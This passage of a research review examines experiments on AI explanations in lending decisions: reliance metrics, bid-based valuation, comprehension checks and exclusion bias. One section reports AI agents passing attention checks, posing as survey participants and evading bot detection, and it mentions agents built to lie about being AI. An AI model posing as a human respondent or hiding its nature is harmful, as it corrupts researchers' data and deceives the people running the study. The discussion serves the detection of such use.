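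Unlike Chen and colleagues' study, a study of innovation proposals included a comparison group that worked without AI. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen real submissions to a social impact competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with a written explanation. Recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding the explanation made evaluators follow the recommendations more, but their decisions were no longer better than those of people without AI.

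Evaluators who saw explanations were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The study compared their decisions with the panel's opinion, not with how the proposals turned out. Loan officers might show the same pattern, because a written case against an applicant makes a refusal easier to defend.

### When people defer less to hidden reasons

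In most of these studies, people followed the AI's advice less when its reasons were hidden. In the loan study by He and colleagues, final decisions matched the AI's recommendation less often when participants saw no reasons. The hiring managers, medical students and innovation evaluators also deferred less. This evidence gives little support to the common worry that people follow a model because it is opaque.

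Chan's main experiment is the important exception, because explanations that revealed a penalty for non-White or female borrowers made participants more likely to override the AI. The content of the reasons probably explains the difference. Participants expect a lender to consider "short employment" and "large loan", so seeing these reasons is reassuring, whereas a penalty for race gives them something to object to.

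An average over many loans can hide both effects. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of the AI's advice by 4 points on 90 loans where the reasons look sensible and lower it by 20 points on 10 loans where they look wrong. Average acceptance then rises by 1.6 points, which researchers would report as no effect in most experiments, even though a regulator wants explanations to have exactly these two effects. Researchers can detect them only if they decide in advance which explanations a reasonable person should object to, and then report the results for those loans separately.

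Participants may also know something that makes a sensible-looking reason a bad one. Chen and colleagues told every hiring manager what the AI was missing, so showing its reasoning added nothing on that point. A loan officer, by contrast, often knows something about the borrower that the model doesn't, but can't tell whether it matters without knowing what drove the prediction. Chan's second experiment tests whether people recognise the value of an explanation in that situation by asking how much they would pay for it.

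### How to measure what an explanation is worth to someone

If a researcher just asks participants what they would pay for an explanation, they have no money at stake, and their answers are weak evidence of what it is worth to them. If they have to pay whatever they offer, they have a reason to offer less than it is worth to them. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in 1964, removes this reason because a participant's bid doesn't set the price they pay.

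The participant states the most they would pay. The computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than that amount, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, they pay nothing and get nothing.

Suppose an explanation is worth 30 cents to a participant, and the price can be anything from 0 to 100 cents. Only a bid of 30 ensures that they never regret buying or not buying. With that bid, they would pay 22 cents if the drawn price were 22, and keep their money if it were 45. Bidding 50 would make them pay 45 cents in the second case, a loss of 15 cents, and bidding 10 would make them miss a gain of 8 cents in the first.

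However, participants have little incentive to bid accurately. With these prices, a bid that is off by 10 cents costs the participant half a cent on average, and one that is off by 20 cents costs 2 cents. Many people also treat the procedure like haggling and bid low to get a good deal. The average bid is therefore a poor measure of what an explanation is worth in cents. Comparisons between bids are more reliable, because if people understate both bids by the same proportion, the percentage change between them is still right.

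BDM also avoids the selection problem that optional explanations create. Among people who bid 30 cents, the randomly drawn price determines who sees the explanation, regardless of how suspicious or careful they are. A researcher can therefore compare the decisions of buyers and non-buyers who made the same bid.

### Chan's experiment with bids and a private note

Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, registered the second experiment in September 2025, with 1,000 planned participants. It does not involve race or gender. Participants predict whether a past loan applicant repaid or defaulted, and a correct prediction improves their chance of a bonus. An AI has labelled the applicant "High default risk". Participants can buy a one-line explanation that names the main feature behind the label.

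Each participant bids for the explanation twice. Before the second bid, they learn from a free private note that the applicant spent their two-year employment gap in an accredited training programme. The AI learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that the person had lost a job, so if the gap is the main reason for the label, the label is probably too pessimistic.

To see what the explanation is now worth, a participant has to think through two possibilities before knowing which is true:

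- The explanation names the employment gap. The note then undermines the label, and "repaid" becomes a much better prediction.
- The explanation names something else. The note then has little bearing on the label, and "defaulted" remains the better prediction.

Economists call this contingent reasoning. Before the note, learning the main feature would have given most participants little reason to change their prediction. After the note, they can use that feature to decide which prediction to make, so their bids should rise.

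Chan varied two other things between participants and planned for 250 people in each combination. Half the participants would see a purchased explanation before making their final prediction, and half only after locking it in. Bids in the second group reflect curiosity, because the explanation comes too late to improve the prediction. Half the participants also received a short tutorial explaining the two possibilities.

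According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, bids fell by 25.6% after participants read the note. They rose only among participants who had taken the tutorial, by 23.7%. Chan concludes that participants failed to reason contingently and undervalued explanations that complemented what they knew.

### Whether the fall in bids shows a failure of reasoning

The note always came second, so the fall from the first bid to the second combines the effect of the note with the effect of bidding again. People may bid less the second time because they are less curious, want to finish, or have worked out how the procedure works and become more careful with money. If the computer carried out the first purchase immediately, some participants also knew the main feature by then and had no reason to pay for it again. Any of these effects could hide an increase in how much participants valued the explanation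 as a guide to their prediction.

A participant who reasons perfectly well might also bid less. An applicant's file contains many facts, and the researcher has chosen to send a note about the employment gap, so the participant may naturally infer that the gap drove the label. The note partly replaces the explanation for someone who is already fairly sure of this, since they can predict "repaid" straight away and have little use for a line of text that will probably confirm what they think.

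The group that sees the explanation too late can help with the first problem. Their bids should show the same boredom and growing caution, but they have no reason to value the explanation more after the note. If their bids fall by 40% and the bids of those who see it in time fall by 10%, the overall fall would be about 25%, close to the published figure. Those who see it in time would still have recognised a good deal of the explanation's new value. If bids fall by 25% in both groups, participants apparently didn't recognise that new value at all. The Harvard summary gives only the overall fall, so it fits either pattern.

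The tutorial result is better evidence for Chan's interpretation. Both groups bid in the same order, so boredom can't explain why one group's bids rose and the other's fell. The size of the effect is less clear, because the summary doesn't give the baseline for the 23.7% rise. Suppose everyone first bids 40 cents, and the group without the tutorial then bids about 30 cents. The tutorial group's second bid is 49 cents if the rise is relative to its first bid, or 37 cents if it is relative to the other group's second bid. The summary's wording favours the first reading. Under the second, even participants who had been taught the logic would have bid less after the note than before it.

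The tutorial may also have worked partly by suggestion, because showing participants how an explanation can be useful hints that it is worth buying. The late group again provides a check. These participants have already made their prediction, so the explanation doesn't help them. If they understood the logic, the tutorial should not change their bids. If it raised their bids too, they were probably responding to the hint.

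Chan also reports that the explanations improved accuracy. The registration describes the task as a prediction about "a specific loan applicant". If every participant judged the same person, that improvement depends on how one loan turned out. An explanation that persuades people to answer "repaid" will improve accuracy if this applicant repaid and reduce it if the applicant defaulted, however good the reasoning.

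The results show that many people probably don't work out for themselves how an explanation would combine with what they know, because otherwise the tutorial would have taught them little. The 25.6% fall is poor evidence of how large this failure is. It would be better to show some participants the note before their only bid and have others bid once without it. Chan sketched something close to this in the registration of his main experiment, with a separate quarter of the sample for each combination of model (simple or complex) and private information (present or absent), although another part of the document describes the note as varying within each participant. A smaller change would be to add a group that bids twice and, between the two bids, reads a note of equal length that is irrelevant to the loan. Reversing the order for half of the participants wouldn't fix the problem, since nobody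 can forget the note once they have read it.

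## Checking that participants understand, pay attention and are human

A low bid in Chan's second experiment can mean that the participant didn't want the explanation or that they didn't understand the bidding. Loan decisions can be ambiguous in the same way. A participant might press "Approve" for a borrower the AI would reject, believing that the AI makes the final decision. The data would show an override, even though the participant thought they were only giving an opinion.

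Researchers use comprehension checks to test whether participants have understood the task or the payment rule. Attention checks are simpler and require only something that anyone reading the screen can do, such as choosing "disagree" on a particular line. A participant can therefore pass every attention check and still think that "high risk" means the borrower is certain to default.

### What to ask

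The sample questions below are for a study in which a lender will act on some of the answers. Participants start with 40 cents per loan, gain 10 cents if they approve a borrower who repays, and lose the 40 cents if they approve one who defaults.

| Topic | Question | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer | What the participant wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose loan is at stake | If we select your response, what will your answers do? | Decide whether real applicants get loans | Nothing, because the applicants are invented | The choice affects nobody |
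| Accepting and overriding | The AI recommends rejection and you press "Approve". What happens? | The lender makes the loan | The AI decides | A click is only an opinion |
| The bonus | You reject a borrower who would have repaid. How much of your 40 cents do you keep? | All of it | None of it | The bonus rewards correct predictions |
| The risk label | The AI gives 100 borrowers a 25% risk of default each and labels them all "high risk". If it is accurate, about how many will default? | 25 | All 100 | "High risk" means "will default" |

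Each wrong option should match a plausible mistake, so that the researcher can tell what went wrong. Participants who answer "none of it" to the bonus question think the study pays for accuracy, so they will approve anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying, although the real break-even is 80%. Without the check, a researcher would probably mistake those approvals for distrust of the AI.

The right answers also depend on the design. If the study uses past loans, participants should know that the lender has already made the loan and that their decision can't affect the borrower.

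One question is a weak filter, because a participant who clicks at random passes a four-option question 25% of the time, compared with 0.4% for passing four such questions. If the software marks wrong answers and allows a second try at each question, these rates rise to 50% and 6%.

### Chan's check and his defences against bots

Chan registered his main comprehension question and its correct answer. He asked participants what their answers would do if the software selected their response. To stay in the analysis, they had to choose the option saying that their answers would determine whether the private lender approved loans for two real borrowers. This question covers the first topic in the table, but someone could answer it correctly and still misread the bonus rule. Chan mentions attention and comprehension checks in the plural, so he may have tested that separately.

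Chan also used several checks to detect bots. Participants solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, at the start and again towards the end. The survey included a honeypot, a hidden question that people can't see but a script reading the page's code can, so an answer to it suggests a script. Chan treated a response as suspicious if the later CAPTCHA took much longer than the first, apparently more than twice as long. This rule could easily flag people too, such as someone who solves the first puzzle in four seconds and a harder one in nine.

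In April 2025, Chan also planned to ask participants to paste copyrighted song lyrics into a text box, on the theory that chatbots refuse to reproduce them. This test is missing from the September registration. It would have depended on how AI companies set up their models, which they can change at any time.

Chan also preregistered that he would analyse only participants who passed both the bot detection and the attention check. He applied the same rule to the second experiment, where he also listed comprehension accuracy and time spent on each page as outcomes. Reporting these outcomes by arm would show whether some versions of the task were harder to understand than others.

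### Exclude, retry or keep everyone

Excluding people who fail a check is the simplest policy, and it does little harm at the start of a study. The donation experiment *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* screened out eight people who failed preregistered attention or bot checks before they could continue, so all 600 people in the recruited sample had passed.

The second policy is to explain the mistake and let participants try again. This keeps more people, some of whom will now understand the task, but others may pass the second time by elimination. Prolific requires researchers to offer a second chance (Xu and Malkin, 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*). Some researchers use questions only as reminders. After participants had passed comprehension and attention checks, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked them further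 questions about the decision-maker they were judging, to refresh the details, and excluded nobody for wrong answers.

Researchers can also keep everyone, record their first answers to the checks, and report results both for the full sample and for those who passed. Keeping everyone dilutes the measured effect. If 20% of participants ignore the screen, an explanation that changes the others' override rate by 10 percentage points will appear to change it by 8, and the researcher will need over 50% more participants to detect it equally well. Many researchers exclude people to avoid this dilution, but doing so after the arms have begun to differ can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

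### How exclusion can create an effect

Suppose half the participants in a study are careful and override the AI 40% of the time, while the other half are careless and override it 10% of the time. If the treatment affects no one, the override rate is 25% in both arms.

The researcher asks participants a comprehension question about the pay rule in their own arm and drops everyone who gets it wrong. In arm A, the bonus is a flat 50 cents, and 80% of the careless participants answer correctly. In arm B, the bonus depends on repayment, and only 20% of the careless participants answer correctly. All the careful participants pass in both arms.

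| Per 100 participants | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful participants who pass | 50 | 50 |
| Careless participants who pass | 40 | 10 |
| Overrides among those who pass | 20 + 4 = 24 | 20 + 1 = 21 |
| Override rate among those who pass | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Override rate among everyone | 25% | 25% |

The harder question removed more careless people from arm B, so the researcher would wrongly report that repayment pay raises overrides by 8.3 percentage points. A larger sample would only make this result look more certain.

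Excluding participants who fail can just as easily hide a real effect. If arm B's pay rule lowered everyone's override rate by 8 points, the rates among those who passed would be 26.7% and 27.0% in the two arms, and the researcher would report no effect.

Post-treatment conditioning means selecting or adjusting the data by something the treatment may have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Dropping participants by a criterion that the treatment affects undoes the balance that random assignment created between the arms, including in traits nobody measured. Controlling for comprehension scores in a regression causes the same problem.

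Post-treatment conditioning is common even among specialists. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found it in 35. About a quarter of the 75 dropped cases or analysed a subset based on a post-treatment variable. In nine articles, the researchers' own analyses showed that the treatment had affected the variable they conditioned on.

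A large gap in pass rates between arms, like the 90% in arm A and 60% in arm B in the example, is a warning sign. But equal pass rates don't prove that the same kinds of people passed in each arm. If one arm loses 20 careless people per 100 and the other loses 20 careful ones, both have a pass rate of 80%, yet the remaining participants override the AI's advice 28.8% of the time in the first arm and 21.3% in the second.

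If the software ends the survey as soon as someone fails, the researcher can't analyze the full sample, because the people removed never made a loan decision. The best available estimate is then a range. In arm A, the 10 people removed could have added anywhere from 0 to 10 overrides, so the true rate lies between 24% and 34%. In arm B, with 40 missing, it lies between 21% and 61%. The effect of repayment pay on overrides could therefore be anywhere from a 13-point drop to a 37-point rise.

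### Where to put the checks

A check that can exclude people is safest before random assignment, when all participants have seen the same screens. Questions about whose loan is at stake, what the buttons do and what the risk label means can usually go there. If the bonus differs between arms, a question about it has to come after assignment, so I'd explain wrong answers, let people try again, and keep everyone in the study.

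Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, propose screening participants even earlier. Researchers first run a baseline study on a broad group, then invite only those who gave high-quality answers to take part in the main experiment. This avoids post-treatment bias, but the sample may no longer resemble the people the researcher wants to study. If screening in the example worked perfectly, only careful participants would remain and the override rate would be 40% in both arms. The comparison between arms would be sound, but 40% would be a poor estimate of the override rate in a workforce where half the people are careless.

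Early questions can also change how people behave later. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off in choosing when to measure participant characteristics for use in the analysis. Measuring them after the treatment risks post-treatment bias, while measuring them beforehand may prime participants to respond differently to the treatment. A comprehension check might also prime participants. Confirming that the borrowers are real may lead participants to treat them more kindly, and working out that 75 of 100 "high risk" borrowers will repay gives participants practice with probability that may affect their later decisions.

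Chan did not state in the public registration whether his comprehension question came before or after assignment. The second CAPTCHA comes near the end, so at least one of his exclusions follows the treatment. How much this matters depends on how many people he removed from each arm. About 45% of neutrally paid participants opened the explanation, compared with 36% of lender-aligned ones, according to the earlier estimate. In the worst case, none of the excluded neutral participants would have opened it and all of the excluded lender-aligned ones would have. If the checks removed 3% of each arm, the true gap would still be nearly 6 points in that case. If they removed 15%, the lender-aligned group would have the higher rate.

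### Language models that answer surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), an AI agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, so ordinary attention checks can't establish that a respondent is human. Multiple-choice comprehension checks can't either. Xu and Malkin gave theirs to three commercial chatbots, and all three answered correctly.

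It is harder to establish how often AI fills in surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 people and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when a participant copied survey text out and pasted outside text in, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific met this standard, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, and nobody knows for certain which suspects used AI.

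Surprisingly, only 67.4% of the participants suspected of using a chatbot passed the comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that people who paste in a chatbot's text for open-ended questions may answer the multiple-choice ones on their own, without much care. They conclude that comprehension checks remain useful. But 41 of the 46 suspected participants came from Mechanical Turk, which had problems long before chatbots, so this is largely a comparison between two platforms.

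Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". For over 96% of the pairs, Mechanical Turk participants who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Screening with common attention checks did not fix this. Many of the supposed bots may be people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes finding workers abroad who know little English and fill in surveys for money.

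Open-ended questions are better than multiple-choice ones at separating people from chatbots, at least for now. Xu and Malkin asked participants who they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected chatbots named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected chatbots said something like "sphere", while most of the others said "round" or "circle".

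These patterns probably won't last. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that software for detecting AI-written text easily spots simple AI use, but does little better than chance against agents that keep up a consistent persona throughout a survey. The agents still left traces in their behaviour across the whole survey. A typical loan experiment collects many clicks and hardly any writing, so researchers would have to rely on such traces anyway.

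Xu and Malkin also tested three commercial agents that can operate a web browser, in 270 runs in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 of its runs. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 of 90, but none of the 30 in which an opening page asked for answers from real people. Perplexity's agent completed seven of its 30 runs with that page. Agents that finished the survey nearly always disclosed that they were AI when asked at the end. Requesting human answers and asking directly about AI therefore stop or expose many off-the-shelf agents, but would do little against an agent built to lie.

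### The platforms' replies

Companies that supply survey participants accept that AI agents can pass the usual checks but deny that many are doing so. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded and partly staffed. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses showed poor comprehension and consistency, which looks more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Chatbots that the researchers tested on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

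The result depends on Prolific's own detection tool. In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But only five AI systems completed those 125 surveys, 25 each, so the test is weak evidence of how well the tool would detect an unfamiliar agent. Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool.

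Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that poses as a member of a survey platform. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. To earn money on a platform such as Prolific, an agent would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid detection across many studies. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it, as they disclose, but the distinction is still a good one. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes unannounced identity checks in which members have one hour to record a live video selfie, which is compared with their identity document. An agent can't pass this check alone, but a real person can pass it and then let an agent answer the surveys.

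Independent evidence also favours Prolific over Mechanical Turk. Celebi and colleagues compared online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory, and found high data quality on some platforms but not others. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which cites their figures, 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of 240 agent runs. The video check is much more informative than Chan's hidden question, because an agent that views the screen as a person does has no reason to fill in a box it can't see.

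Chan's defences were nevertheless probably adequate for his main experiment. He recruited on Prolific and planned to finish in September 2025, the month before Perplexity released its browser agent to the public. He used similar defences in the second experiment, but its registered end date was 31 December 2025, so some participants could have used such an agent. A researcher who copied his design in late 2026 would need stronger defences.

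A few automated responses in every arm only slightly weaken a comparison. If 8% of responses come from software that clicks the same way in every arm, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 9.2. If 83.7% do, it shrinks to 1.6, which makes the study worthless. But agents that read the screen may behave differently across arms. If an agent reacts to an explanation, its reaction becomes part of the measured effect, and a CAPTCHA at the end cannot separate it from the human participants' reactions.

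### Real participants who ask an AI

In loan experiments, unlike most surveys, participants can alter their own treatment by opening a chatbot in another tab and asking which of the two borrowers to fund. They are human, so they pass every bot check, and they may understand the task perfectly. But a participant in the arm without AI has then received AI advice, and one in the arm with hidden reasons may get a plausible explanation of why the model rejected the borrower, although the chatbot has no access to the model.

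Participants in the hidden-reasons arm who get an explanation from a chatbot make the arms more alike. If an explanation raises acceptance by 8 percentage points, and a tenth of the people in that arm get an equally persuasive one from a chatbot, the measured difference falls to 7.2 points. That loss is small, but it grows in proportion to the number of people who use a chatbot this way.

Estimates of how many participants use AI vary. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of the Prolific participants surveyed reported no use of AI in their work on the platform, and the rest said they used it for minor changes to their wording. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier survey in which 34% admitted using a language model. People may underreport AI use because they could lose their accounts for it, and both figures mostly concern written answers. Participants who choose between two buttons have less writing to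 hand off to AI, but a bonus for correct decisions gives them another reason to consult it.

It is difficult to prevent participants from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use it, the share suspected of doing so fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people per group this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. The block also wouldn't stop someone from typing two borrowers' details into a phone.

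Software can record how often participants leave the survey tab, but people leave for many reasons, and Xu and Malkin found that tab switching alone produced many false alarms and missed many suspects. Excluding people for switching tabs could also bring back the false gap, because participants who are shown no reasons have more cause to look for them elsewhere. It is better to keep these participants in the main analysis and ask everyone at the end whether they used an AI, promising that the answer won't affect their pay.

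## Measuring reliance and interpreting overrides

After any exclusions, the data record the AI's recommendation and the participant's final decision for each case, and sometimes the participant's first answer and the correct decision. Researchers compute several measures of reliance from these data, which can give very different impressions of the same people.

### Six measures

| Measure | Formula |
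|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions |
| Switching rate | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it |
| Acceptance of right advice | Right recommendations accepted ÷ right recommendations |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ loans on which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right |
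| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | First answers kept ÷ loans on which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong |

The acceptance rate can be calculated from just the recommendations and the final clicks, so it is the only measure available for Chan's main experiment. But it can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 loans, and each loan has two possible answers. One group of participants accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. Another accepts 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the first decides 62 loans correctly and the second 83.

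| Per 100 loans | Accepts 80% and 80% | Accepts 95% and 45% | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 | 66.5 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 24 | 13.5 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 6 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 83% | 70% |

Both groups have an acceptance rate of 80%. One would do better by accepting everything without reading a single file, while the other beats the AI by 13 percentage points. If p is the AI's accuracy, A the acceptance of right advice and W the acceptance of wrong advice, then

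share of correct decisions = p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Overriding improves on the AI only if people override more wrong recommendations than right ones. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong. A group that follows 95% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones improves on the AI, because it overrides 16.5 wrong recommendations and only 3.5 right ones. A group that follows 80% of both does worse than the AI, because it overrides 6 wrong recommendations and 14 right ones.

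The share of correct decisions isn't enough by itself either. If the 80-and-80 group started accepting 90% of all advice, it would get 66% of loans right instead of 62%, although it still couldn't tell good advice from bad. Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. Every paper should therefore report A and W separately.

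A and W have a weakness too, because they include loans on which the participant would have agreed with the AI anyway. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR, which count only the loans where the first answer and the recommendation differ. When a loan has two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. If w is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, then

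switching rate = w × RAIR + (1 − w) × (1 − RSR)

If w is 60%, a switching rate of 50% could come from people who switch at random (RAIR and RSR both 50%) or from people who are good at judging when to switch (RAIR 70%, RSR 80%). Participants with the GPT-4 chatbot did very badly on RSR in the study by He and colleagues.

Both ratios need a lot of data. Suppose a participant judges ten loans, the AI is wrong on three, and the participant is right 60% of the time without advice. RSR counts only the loans that the AI gets wrong and the participant initially gets right, which is 1.8 loans on average. About one participant in 16 would have none. One person's score is therefore mostly noise, though a ratio pooled over a whole experimental arm is usable.

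Experiments with these ratios show that explanations can improve one while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with feature-based ones, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the reverse in an image-classification experiment with 126 participants, where explanations shown with confidence scores raised RSR and lowered RAIR. The examples seem to have made people more deferential to the AI, and the explanations with confidence scores less so, so neither result is good evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

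It would be much easier to ask participants how much they rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance followed the AI's advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it and about 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations.

Researchers haven't settled on a standard measure of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that were published since 2018 and measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. They found three competing views of what the term means. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which RAIR and RSR require. "Over-reliance rates" from two papers may not be comparable,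 because the papers may use different denominators.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong loans

By the usual definition, the 80-and-80 group mainly over-relies on the AI, because it accepts 24 wrong recommendations and overrides only 14 right ones. But it would make eight more correct decisions if it accepted every recommendation, which suggests that it relies on the AI too little.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, 2024) point out this contradiction in published studies. They attribute it to the usual definition, which counts reliance as appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. This definition doesn't separate judging how likely the AI is to be right from deciding whether to follow it. Someone who follows advice that is 90% likely to be right counts as over-reliant if the advice turns out to be wrong. The definition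 also treats all mistakes alike, whether the person's own answer was nearly as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely.

Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. This is the switching rate, which is narrower than the acceptance rate. They compare each participant with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the participant and the AI are each right in each kind of case, and picks the answer more likely to earn a reward. Over-reliance means switching more often than this decision-maker would.

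Suppose a participant's first answers differ from the AI's on 40 loans. On 20 ordinary files, the AI is right 80% of the time. The other 20 files contain a note that the AI hasn't seen, and it is right on only 30% of them. The best policy is to follow the AI on the ordinary files and keep the first answer on the files with notes, which gives 16 + 14 = 30 correct decisions. Always following the AI gives 22, and always keeping the first answer gives 18.

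The framework uses four scores:

- R is the score of the best policy, here 30.
- R₀ is the better of the two blanket policies, here 22.
- B is the participant's actual score.
- Rₘ is the best score available to someone who switches as often as the participant does but chooses the loans perfectly.

The participant's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

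| When the participant follows the AI | B | Rₘ | Decisions lost by switching too much or too little | Decisions lost by switching on the wrong loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the 20 ordinary files | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| On 20 files picked at random | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| On 30 files picked at random | 21 | 26 | 4 | 5 |
| On all 40 files | 22 | 22 | 8 | 0 |

Dividing the losses by R − R₀, which is 8 here, expresses them as a share of what the person and the AI could gain by combining their strengths. The participant who follows the AI on 20 random files has exactly the right level of reliance but the worst score in the table. This participant needs to learn that the notes matter, and being told to trust the AI more or less wouldn't help. The participant who follows the AI on all 40 files needs to learn when to override it. Researchers can also use cents instead of the number of correct decisions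 in these formulas, so that a default counts more than a missed customer.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. The participants did switch to the AI's answer too often, but nearly all of their loss in performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by also using their own judgement, so an experiment like this can't show whether people add anything to an AI.

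The size of the discrimination losses is uncertain. Every review or test question is unique, so the main analysis let the imaginary decision-maker learn from the experiment's own outcomes. She is therefore right whenever either the person or the AI was right, which nobody could achieve in practice. Guo and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases. Loan files with six or seven facts are easier to group than text, so a loan experiment should allow a better estimate.

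### What an explanation could be worth

The same approach can put a ceiling on the effect of showing the AI's reasons. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define three values of an explanation:

- The theoretic value is how much better a rational person would do with the facts of each case than with only the overall rates.
- The human-complementary value is how much better that person would do with the facts of each case than with only the decisions people make before they see the explanation.
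- The behavioural value is the difference in average score between people who see the explanation and people who don't, under random assignment.

Suppose 16 of 20 past loans were repaid, so approving all of them gets 16 right. If the best possible use of the files would get 18 right, the theoretic value is two loans. If people's decisions without explanations already contain enough information to get 17 right, that leaves a human-complementary value of one loan. An explanation that raises the average participant's score by half a loan improves accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but that is half of the available improvement.

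The explanation adds nothing for the rational person. A SHAP chart is calculated from the borrower's features and the model's prediction, so someone who has both and can use them perfectly already has everything the chart contains. Guo and colleagues prove this and conclude that anyone who offers explanations is assuming that people don't use this information perfectly. That assumption seems safe, because the rational person in the proof knows how every combination of features relates to repayment, while a participant in a loan experiment usually doesn't know which features the model weighs most heavily. Chan's bidders could therefore have good reason to pay for a line of text that the rational person would ignore.

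The framework, as applied to repayment, also leaves out fairness. It scores a decision by its payoff in each state of the world. If the only uncertainty is whether the borrower repays, an explanation that reveals a penalty for race has no value, even though such an explanation changed what people did in Chan's experiment. A researcher could include the penalty in the state and the payoff, but would then have to decide how much money avoiding it is worth.

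Guo and colleagues apply the three values to the fake-review experiment. Compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, highlighting the words that drove the prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no reasons, so most of the gain probably came from people deferring more to an AI that was much more accurate than they were. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that anyone understood the explanation.

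In a second experiment, on judging whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People's own decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, so the researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot without explanations. A similar pilot would be cheap for a loan experiment, and without one, explanations are unlikely to help. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

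### When a loss counts as bias

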